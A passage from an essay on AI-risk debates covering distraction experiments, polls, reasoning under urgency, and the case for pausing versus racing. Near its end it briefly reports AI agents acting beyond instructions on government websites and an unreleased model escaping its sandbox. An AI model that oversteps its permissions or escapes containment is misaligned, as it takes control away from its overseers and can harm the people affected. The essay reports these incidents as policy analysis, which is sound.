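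Most of their counterexamples show only that people still dealt with present harms after the warnings of 2023. That is compatible with the Distraction Argument, which is that people would have done more without the warnings. Testing the argument properly requires comparing people who have heard such warnings with similar people who have not.

### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, made that comparison in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

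The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about its immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in the answers would come from the subject rather than the writing.

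Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be. The table shows how much higher or lower the group that read about existential threats scored than the control group.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
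| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about existential threats made people somewhat more worried about such threats, and in February they also increased worry about immediate harms. Testing many outcomes will produce some differences by chance. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, only the two results for existential harm and the February result for immediate harm were statistically significant.

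The fall of 0.42 points in May is the only result that suggests distraction. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance of 0.05. If the fall was real, reading about extinction made people think that problems such as bias and job losses mattered slightly less. But the larger experiment in June found a small rise. Its p-value implies that the true effect in June probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so any distraction was probably small. Differences between the experiments might explain the gap. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, while June participants rated all of them.

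In every group in the June experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising because existential harm would mean the end of humanity. Perhaps people find it hard to rate a biased hiring system and extinction on the same ten-point scale.

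In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussing distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. The participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. They could also rate every harm as serious, so their ratings don't show how a legislator with time for only one AI bill would choose.

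### Which warnings move people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did make people choose between messages about AI. They want governments to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and they were looking for messages that would get the public to demand it. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most and least likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each with four of the messages.

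Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond more to dangers they can connect to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations for AI. The scores also depend on the wording. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt "what's even real anymore", was so unpopular that it lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. Each theme had only three messages, so a better-written warning about extinction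 might have scored higher. People who say a message would prompt them to call Congress also may not make the call.

Google searches fit the same pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the statement on extinction came out, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose during news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. This coverage of one family seems to have increased public interest in regulating AI more than the warnings from AI's inventors did.

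A message that hardly moves the public is unlikely to distract it much, but it's also a poor way to build support for preventing extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children, then using that support to win measures that would help against every kind of risk, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. They warn that such campaigns may stop at shallow measures like age limits for chatbots.

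Warnings of extinction could distract ministers, donors and senators from present harms even if most voters are unmoved. This could matter because, as Trippenbach and colleagues point out, officials and organised interests have more influence over policy when the public does not treat an issue as a priority.

### American opinion in 2026

Polls give a wider picture of public concern, though they can't show what caused it. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it was 52% again in June 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% in 2022 to 9% in 2026. The jump in concern came in the year of the open letters, which was also the first full year in which people could use ChatGPT.

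One poll from September 2026 asked about both sorts of worry. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults questioned thought so, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm, and slightly fewer than half did so for competing with China.

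Other polls also find plenty of concern about jobs, whereas one would expect such concern to lag if fear of losing control of AI had pushed out everyday worries. In a Bentley-Gallup survey reported by Semafor, nearly eight in ten adults expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and nearly four in ten think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* finds Americans more pessimistic about disinformation and jobs than people in most of the 32 countries surveyed.

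Responses to such questions depend on their wording, and many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. Roser (2026) therefore compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious (53% against 29%).

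People can be concerned about AI without considering it a priority. In the June 2025 five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Campaigners against biased algorithms and campaigners against superintelligence may both be losing more attention to these problems than to each other.

### Money, laws and a place in the debate

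The critics also make this charge about institutions, but the evidence for that is older and weaker. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis of attention and resources, which found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while existential risk was in the news. Interest in existential risk had no statistically clear effect on Google searches for most present harms or for the people who campaign against them. When searches for existential risk rose, searches for copyright fell somewhat, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by a similar amount. The method could not rule out other causes for either change.

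Grants followed a similar pattern. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. Gebru's research institute received $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three. That November, ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in funding. But foundations take months to approve a grant, and a slow shift in what donors, or young researchers choosing a career, think is important would not show up in a few months of data.

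According to a figure Müller and Spielkamp cite, Open Philanthropy alone had directed $336 million to AI safety research. That is far more than the Ford Foundation's grants, but a large budget for one cause does not show that another lost money. Open Philanthropy grew out of the effective altruism movement, and without its concern about AI it might well have spent more on pandemics or global health. Evidence for the Distraction Argument would have to show that donors moved money from present harms to existential risk, or would otherwise have funded work on present harms.

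Their example of political influence has the same gap. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about existential risk had access to an important office, but not which subjects Heinrich would have pursued without them. Access still matters, because places on a senator's staff or at a hearing are limited in a way that public concern is not. At the 2023 UK summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness together.

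State laws since then suggest that legislators can deal with both. In autumn 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and SB 243, which requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. New York and Illinois have also adopted laws aimed at the largest developers. Some provisions, such as SB 53's protections for whistleblowers, could help with more than one kind of harm, since an employee who knows about a dangerous model may need much the same protection as one who knows about a smaller scandal. But publishing a safety plan falls well short of the disclosure of training data that Gebru and colleagues asked for.

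### What the two sides disagree about

Müller and Spielkamp present the dispute largely as a clash between a moral outlook based on calculation and one based on rights. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found something different when they studied guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast. They used several AI models to break down what guests had said about AI between 2018 and March 2026 into conclusions and the premises behind them. Then they paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for where the reasoning first diverged.

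About 40% of these basic disagreements were over what causes what, such as whether a network of well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one. Another 26% were over forecasts, 19% over present facts, and only 11% over values. Both sides generally agreed that extinction would be terrible. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can count as real, but there were too few of these arguments to be sure.

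The guests are not a representative sample of the people in this dispute, because the host chooses them and the conversation leans towards science and technology. Campaigners against wrongful arrests or biased welfare systems may hardly appear. The show still gives limited evidence of who gets heard, as its guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, compared with 120 about jobs and 98 about relationships. But it is one podcast, and the count cannot show whether guests would have talked more about jobs if they had talked less about extinction.

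If disagreement about what AI will do is the main problem, some of the quarrel over distraction depends on it too. Calling something a distraction implies that it deserves less attention than it gets. If AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within a decade, a legislature could be right to spend some of the time it had planned for facial recognition on that risk instead. If the chance were one in a million, even a small loss to the campaign against wrongful arrests would be hard to justify. The critics have a stronger complaint about warnings that lead to no useful action, because a speech about extinction that takes up a hearing without reducing the risk wastes the time of people on both sides.

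## Whether urgency weakens reasoning about AI

Warnings about AI could also do harm by making people reason badly about AI itself. Someone who believes that time is running out may treat a possibility as a fact, or let the size of the stakes outweigh any doubt about how likely the outcome is. They may keep postponing a deadline without revising the claim behind it, or treat disagreement as a delay too dangerous to allow. People can make these mistakes about a real danger, so finding them in someone's argument does not show that AI is safe.

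### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised how ethicists discussed nanotechnology and plans to enhance the human body. He objected to arguments that begin with a technology that might one day exist and end with a consequence that demands attention now. An example is the argument that if tiny machines could assemble goods molecule by molecule within 20 to 50 years, people must prepare for global abundance and a new kind of economy. The first half describes something merely possible, but by the second half it seems to be on its way, and discussion turns to how to prepare for it.

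His clearest example is immortality. If people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research will soon stop ageing is already "complicit with murder", and the speaker no longer has to show that the research is likely to work.

An extrapolation can also contain a hidden "if". Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed patients spell out words. The best systems had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, at a similar rate of progress patients might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. But two measurements are not enough to establish the rate of progress. If the speed rose by the same amount every year, it would reach about 170 bits a minute in 2020,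 whereas if it multiplied by 20 every four years, it would pass 1.4 million.

Nordmann thought people had handled global warming better, because they first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it without assuming any scientific breakthrough. Some arguments about AI also start from present conditions. METR measured how fast one company's models were improving, and Carlsmith assigned a probability to each premise of his argument. A campaigner who says "when superintelligence arrives" without this kind of evidence or estimate is assuming that it will arrive.

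Human-level AI was one of Nordmann's examples of speculation. Bostrom had written that anyone who pictured 2050 without it was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann accused him of inferring "this is as likely as not" from "nobody can be sure this is impossible". That would be a bad inference, but Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility. This was good advice, given how far AI has advanced since.

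### What 81 academic papers contain

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for weak reasoning of this kind in academic work. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of scholarly publications, for works that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that used phrases such as "rogue AI". They found 188 works, not counting duplicates, and narrowed these to 110 by reading the abstracts and then to 81 by reading the full texts. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81.

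Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people, often through games and tests. A considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire them. They also tended to switch from discussing AI to discussing AGI at that point, and to define AGI poorly. This is a fair criticism of those papers, but the main argument about loss of control depends only on a machine being capable and having the wrong goals, whether or not it is conscious.

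Numerical estimates were very common. One author put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5%. Two others suggested that building AI agents from language models could cut the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures look objective, give their authors the status of "experts" and imply a duty to act. The 0.05% figure shows that false precision can reassure people as well as alarm them.

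Some papers described AGI as arriving suddenly, leaving people little time to react. The reviewers complained that this literature is unclear about which warning signs to look for, and noted its dramatic language, such as "going rogue" and "gaining the upper hand". Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on. Thorstad was one of the few who did, arguing that growth in AI's abilities would run into physical limits and resource shortages.

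The review is weaker evidence about urgency than it first appears. Search terms such as "rogue AI" favor papers about AI going rogue, which partly explains the dramatic language. Bareis and colleagues describe what "many" or "few" papers did without giving counts, and they had no comparison group of calmer papers. Their search left out preprints, forum posts and most books, where much of the debate takes place, and they acknowledge that critics of existential risk also seem to publish elsewhere. The review also predates METR's measurements and the advances of 2026.

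Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible dangers that policymakers must prioritise. That does not follow from their findings, because a danger can be plausible even when the arguments for it are bad. The review shows that loose definitions and poorly supported forecasts passed peer review, but not how common they are or that a sense of urgency produced them.

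### Stakes that outweigh any doubt

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for ten coins and promises an astronomical amount of happiness in return. The victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But if its expected value is too low to justify handing over the coins, the stranger can promise more, so the size of the prize decides the matter and there is no point in arguing about the probability.

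Ignoring tiny probabilities raises problems of its own. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of about 99.8%, and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the chance is below one in a billion trillion, and the person dies that night.

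Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has one of three unwelcome features:

- **Recklessness.** It recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for a minute chance of a large enough prize.
- **Timidity.** It sometimes allows people to refuse a gain of any size in order to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- **Non-transitivity.** It denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

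People who let huge stakes determine their decisions are not making an elementary mistake, because the alternatives are also hard to accept. But they still need to know how likely the outcome is, and they can't infer that from the size of the stakes.

Most people who fear AI do not rely on tiny probabilities. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the EA Forum, points out that people sometimes misapply the term to any case with high stakes. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the same forum, suggests that the worry should not arise for risks of at least one in a million, because people routinely guard against such risks. Pilots, for example, train for jet engine failure, which happens about once in 400,000 flight hours.

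This is a good defence of taking a 10% risk of extinction seriously, but a decision depends on how much a particular action changes that risk. The change may be far less than one in a million, and it is much harder to estimate than the risk itself. A reader of the post describes trying to work out whether a year spent on AI safety would prevent a catastrophe. The estimate needs five quantities, each of which could be wrong by a factor of ten. If all five are wrong by that much in the same direction, the answer is wrong by a factor of 100,000.

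Another reader describes how high stakes can end an argument too early. Someone says a disaster is 1% likely. A critic's objections lower the estimate to 0.1% after a minute and 0.01% after another. The critic has five more objections but no time to give them, and the first speaker replies that even 0.01% is enough, given the stakes. The reader suggests that listeners ask where the estimate would settle if the discussion continued, because an estimate that falls tenfold every minute is probably still much too high.

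### Dates that move

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI attracts money and attention partly because nobody can check the promises about it. Ordinary hype concerns something due soon and often ends in disappointment. In what he calls "deep hype", people promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so no particular failure disproves the promise. He lists nine sources of uncertainty that keep the excitement going, including what AGI means, when it will come, what it will be worth and whether it will kill everyone. Despite these uncertainties, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, the largest sum a private technology start-up had ever raised in one round.

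He adds that forecasts often shift with funding cycles and competition between companies, but his examples do not show this. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, a date that has not yet arrived. In September 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and 3,000 days would end in late 2032. A month later Amodei said powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. These are different people talking about different things, and their dates are fairly close together.

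Changing a forecast is often the right thing to do. Patel, for example, gave his reasons when he moved his date for superintelligence earlier. It would be a bad sign if a date passed and the forecaster named a new one without admitting the first was wrong. Measuring how often this happens would require tracking the same people's forecasts of the same event for many years. Belsunces Gonçalves instead offers a theory supported by selected statements. He also treats AGI as technically infeasible, which makes every date look like hype. AI's progress in 2026 makes that assumption hard to defend.

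### Doubt treated as delay

If every month matters, a person who asks for better evidence can seem to be putting lives at risk. The investor Marc Andreessen made this accusation in 2023, writing that slowing AI down would cause deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder" (quoted in Belsunces Gonçalves). Nordmann had criticised nearly identical reasoning sixteen years earlier.

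Someone who fears extinction could turn Andreessen's accusation against anyone who wants more evidence before a pause, blaming them for failing to slow AI down rather than for slowing it. The accusation therefore doesn't show whether it is worse to delay AI or to delay a pause. To decide that, both accusers would have to compare the lives AI might save with those it might end, and the people they accuse may be the most likely to find mistakes in the comparison.

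There is a little evidence on whether pessimists argue less carefully. In a study of podcast interviews, Koçak and colleagues found that guests gave slightly more premises for pessimistic conclusions about AI (5.85 on average) than for optimistic (5.47) or neutral ones (5.33), so pessimists did not appear to skip more steps. About three-quarters of all conclusions depended on at least one premise that the guest never stated. But the study did not assess whether the premises were true, and an argument with many premises can still be bad. Podcast guests also have plenty of time to talk, even when the subject is urgent.

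To test directly whether urgency weakens reasoning, researchers could give two groups the same arguments about AI, with some errors planted in them, and tell only one group that the decision was due soon. If that group found fewer of the errors, urgency would be at least part of the cause. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines measured how worried people were, not how well they reasoned.

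Laboratory experiments on time pressure give people seconds or minutes to choose, so their findings would apply only partly to decisions about AI. They resemble the situation of an executive who must decide in an afternoon whether to stop a training run, but a parliament with five years to act can commission research and hear from critics, even if its members feel hurried. Research on the language of "climate emergency" would be closer in timescale. But climate campaigners can point to a trend that scientists have measured for decades, so people might react differently to a warning about machines that nobody has built yet.

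### Careless dismissal and the cost of proof

A sense of urgency can also lead governments to fund careful analysis. The governments that met at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 commissioned a series of scientific reviews. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The reviews cover misuse, malfunctions and effects on jobs and society, according to the law firm Wiggin, so worries about extinction helped bring funding to research on many other problems.

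People can be just as careless when they dismiss a danger. The Brookings commentary's main reason for thinking there was "plenty of time" stopped holding after about a year. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that the Future of Life Institute published its March 2023 letter six days after Altman testified to the Senate in May, but the letter came about eight weeks before the testimony. Bareis and colleagues credit Andreessen, among others, with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he is a prominent opponent of slowing AI down. These two errors do not refute either paper, but they show that writers can make mistakes without feeling any urgency about extinction.

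Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on implausible futures. But people have to put some effort into examining a future before they can tell whether it is implausible. A rule against thinking about anything speculative would also prevent them from preparing for unlikely but severe dangers.

Wiggin describes what the international reviewers call an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act quickly on limited evidence may hold back useful innovation, but waiting for enough evidence is also a decision, and it may mean they act too late. Irving's fear that the answers will come too late is an extreme case of this, in which the proof comes at the same time as the disaster.

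### When waiting costs more than it teaches

How long to wait depends on how much people would learn. In MacAskill's example, the right choice is worth 1 unit, and evidence that raises the chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 80% is worth up to 0.2 units.

Now suppose that gathering the evidence takes time, and that the opportunity may disappear in the meantime. Waiting is then worth 0.8 multiplied by the chance that the opportunity is still there. If that chance is 75%, waiting is worth 0.6, the same as acting at once. So waiting is better only if the chance of being too late is below 25%.

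People usually learn less from each extra year of waiting. The table uses invented figures in which the chance of choosing correctly rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last four columns show the expected value of waiting for different yearly chances of losing the opportunity.

| Years of waiting | Chance of choosing correctly | 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
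| 0 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

If the chance of losing the opportunity to act is 20% a year, it is best to act at once. At 10% it is best to wait one year, and at 5% it is best to wait two. The first year of learning is worth a risk of up to about 14%, but the fourth is worth only about 1%. There can therefore be time for some research even in a real emergency, though even a slow danger can be a reason to stop studying and act.

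The answer also depends on how much harm a wrong choice does. Suppose a right choice is worth 1, a wrong choice −1, and missing the opportunity 0, because it leaves things as they are. Acting now with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while choosing later with an 80% chance is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Waiting is better unless the chance of being too late is above two-thirds. But if missing the opportunity is as bad as choosing wrongly, the limit falls back to 25%. People who agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree about waiting, because they differ on whether a harmful policy is worse than no policy.

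The available options can change over time, as can people's knowledge. MacAskill supposes that the best thing a person can do today is worth 1 unit, and that someone later has an even chance of an option worth 2 or one worth 0.5. The later options are worth 1.25 on average, so it is better to leave resources to that person. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the average falls to 0.65, and acting now is better. Stronger AI models might let safety researchers run more informative experiments, or they might be too capable for anyone to switch off.

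A pause in AI development does not count as waiting here, because it might give people more time to learn. Putting off the decision about whether to pause uses up that time.

### Telling a real deadline from a rhetorical one

These calculations and the mistakes that critics describe suggest some questions to ask anyone who says that the time to act is now.

1. **What will be impossible afterwards?** A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so the day before publication is a real deadline for stopping it. The March 2023 letter did worse on this point. It declared that the time for independent review had come, but did not identify anything that people would be unable to do a year later.
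2. **What evidence would move the date?** Good evidence should be able to push a deadline back as well as bring it forward. Someone who brought a forecast forward because METR found that progress had doubled should be willing to push it back if METR finds that progress has slowed.
3. **What would people learn by waiting?** An advocate of acting now should be able to say which uncertainties another year of research would resolve, and how likely the opportunity is to disappear during that year. If the advocate can answer only the second part, the comparison is incomplete.
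4. **Does the argument support this action more than its opposite?** A reader of the forum post on small probabilities proposes this as a test for Pascal's mugging. An unseen stranger might reward people for refusing the mugger, so the promise gives no reason to pay. In the same way, "AI could kill everyone" might lead one person to found a careful AI company and another to try to close every AI company. Each needs a further reason to think that their own plan lowers the risk.
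5. **Would the action still be worthwhile if the danger were ten times less likely?** If so, people can go ahead without settling the probability. If not, the probability matters, and objections to it deserve an answer even if that takes time.
6. **Who benefits if others believe it?** Bareis and colleagues recommend asking whether a speaker has a financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. An interest does not make a deadline false, but it is a good reason to look for evidence from someone who does not share it. Anthropic's redactions make such evidence harder to find.

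## Whether urgency argues for speed, delay or emergency powers

People who agree that the next few years could determine humanity's future often give opposite advice. On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model, a contributor to the forum LessWrong argued that pausing AI would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The next day, the AI Futures Project called for companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and the same week Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency.

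### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom began with an apparently overwhelming argument for speed. The local supercluster of galaxies contains about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity loses more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, therefore seems to have a duty to hurry.

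Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about speed. If the future will last a billion years and each year is worth the same, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the future's value, and so does a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of losing everything. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is far longer than any delay people could realistically cause.

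The exchange rate between risk reduction and delay depends on humanity surviving for a very long time afterwards. In Thorstad's Simple Model, with a 20% existential risk in every century, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth only about five years of delay. That is still longer than most pauses proposed in 2026.

### What delay costs people alive now

Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that the calculation is very different for someone who cares only about people who already exist. About 62 million people die each year, and advanced AI might have saved many of them. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

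In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live about 1,400 years. Measured by life expectancy alone, building it would then be better than never building it unless the risk of it killing everyone exceeded 97%.

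That figure compares building superintelligence with never building it, but most campaigners want to build it later. During a year's delay, about 0.75% of the people now alive would die. If the chance of surviving superintelligence is 50%, as Irving thinks, it would have killed about half of those people anyway. So the delay is worthwhile for the present generation if it lowers the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about 4 points. A fifty-year delay would have to remove the risk entirely, because about half of today's population would be dead by then.

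The two moral views therefore disagree much more about decades than about the next year or two. Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it fully. He warns in his paper that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Age matters too, because an 80-year-old has few years to lose in a gamble where a child could lose seventy.

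### Whether a pause could become permanent

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) fears that a pause would never end. AI has advanced quickly because investors keep putting in more money. If they stopped, the momentum might be very hard to restore, and humanity might miss its only good chance to build superintelligence. The post reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to "if no one builds it, everyone dies".

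A pause in AI development might become permanent. Bostrom's reasoning makes this a serious objection, because never developing the technology could lose nearly as much of the future as extinction would. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The chance of a good future is 80% if development continues without a pause. Pausing changes that to 90% multiplied by the chance that development resumes, so the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of never resuming is below about 11%.

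Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a delay is unlikely to become permanent. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations will have strong reason to return to it. An investment slump could delay them for years, but wolajacy's argument requires the slump to last more or less forever, and wolajacy expects computers to keep improving in the long run.

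### Whether there is a race to lose

Governments usually justify speed differently, by arguing that a rival will otherwise get there first. After meeting the Chinese president Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Amodei wants to slow down, but he too rejects a full stop, partly because he says authoritarian states "must not" build AI first.

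In its strongest form, the argument for speed is that if one country holds back, a rival will build superintelligence anyway. If the rival would use it to dominate the world, or would take less care over safety, then stopping alone makes things worse. A country that accepts this should still ask whether its rival is really racing, and whether its own speed makes the rival go faster.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it encourages governments to treat safety as a handicap and makes it harder for them to talk to each other. It can also start a real race, in which developers neglect safety to get ahead and the winning country may gain dangerous power over everyone else.

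The American "missile gap" shows how this can happen. During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, American intelligence had found that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States still went on to build about a thousand, and the Soviet Union later caught up.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence rather than spreading useful AI through its economy. He warned that American talk of a decisive race might persuade China to start racing. His finding is good evidence against treating the race as a fact in 2025, but China's plans could have changed since, particularly now that American companies report rapid acceleration.

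Even if China is racing, the United States may have room for some delay. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly replaces skilled staff, so the country with more of it could catch up after a delay. The advantage would shrink if export controls on chips failed, or if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate.

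Slowing AI development in the US would also slow China somewhat. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones and may steal American methods, and *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that a US slowdown would leave them less to copy. But slowing down at home could gain only limited time. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, while the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. A delay that long would need an agreement with China. Trump and Xi have agreed to share information about AI dangers, but not to limit the speed of development.

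Companies race each other too. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff and customers, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the "top" safety practices are far from adequate.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from late September 2026 until 1 October. According to Condon, it announced the halt within hours of disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. One agent had found public information from the financial regulator and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had already paused some training that summer after an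 unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without an incident prompting it. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

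The next day, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the results vary widely. The group uses a computer model to simulate many possible courses of AI progress under different assumptions, such as how good AI is at choosing which experiments to run. It can then compare when AI reaches a given ability with and without a delay.

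The figure is so small because Anthropic delayed only one training run and continued its research. Its staff and existing models can keep improving their methods, and the January run can use whatever they find. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the figure is slightly too low.

Measures that restrict the research itself do much better in the group's model. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones, and Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model for such waits in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

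| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
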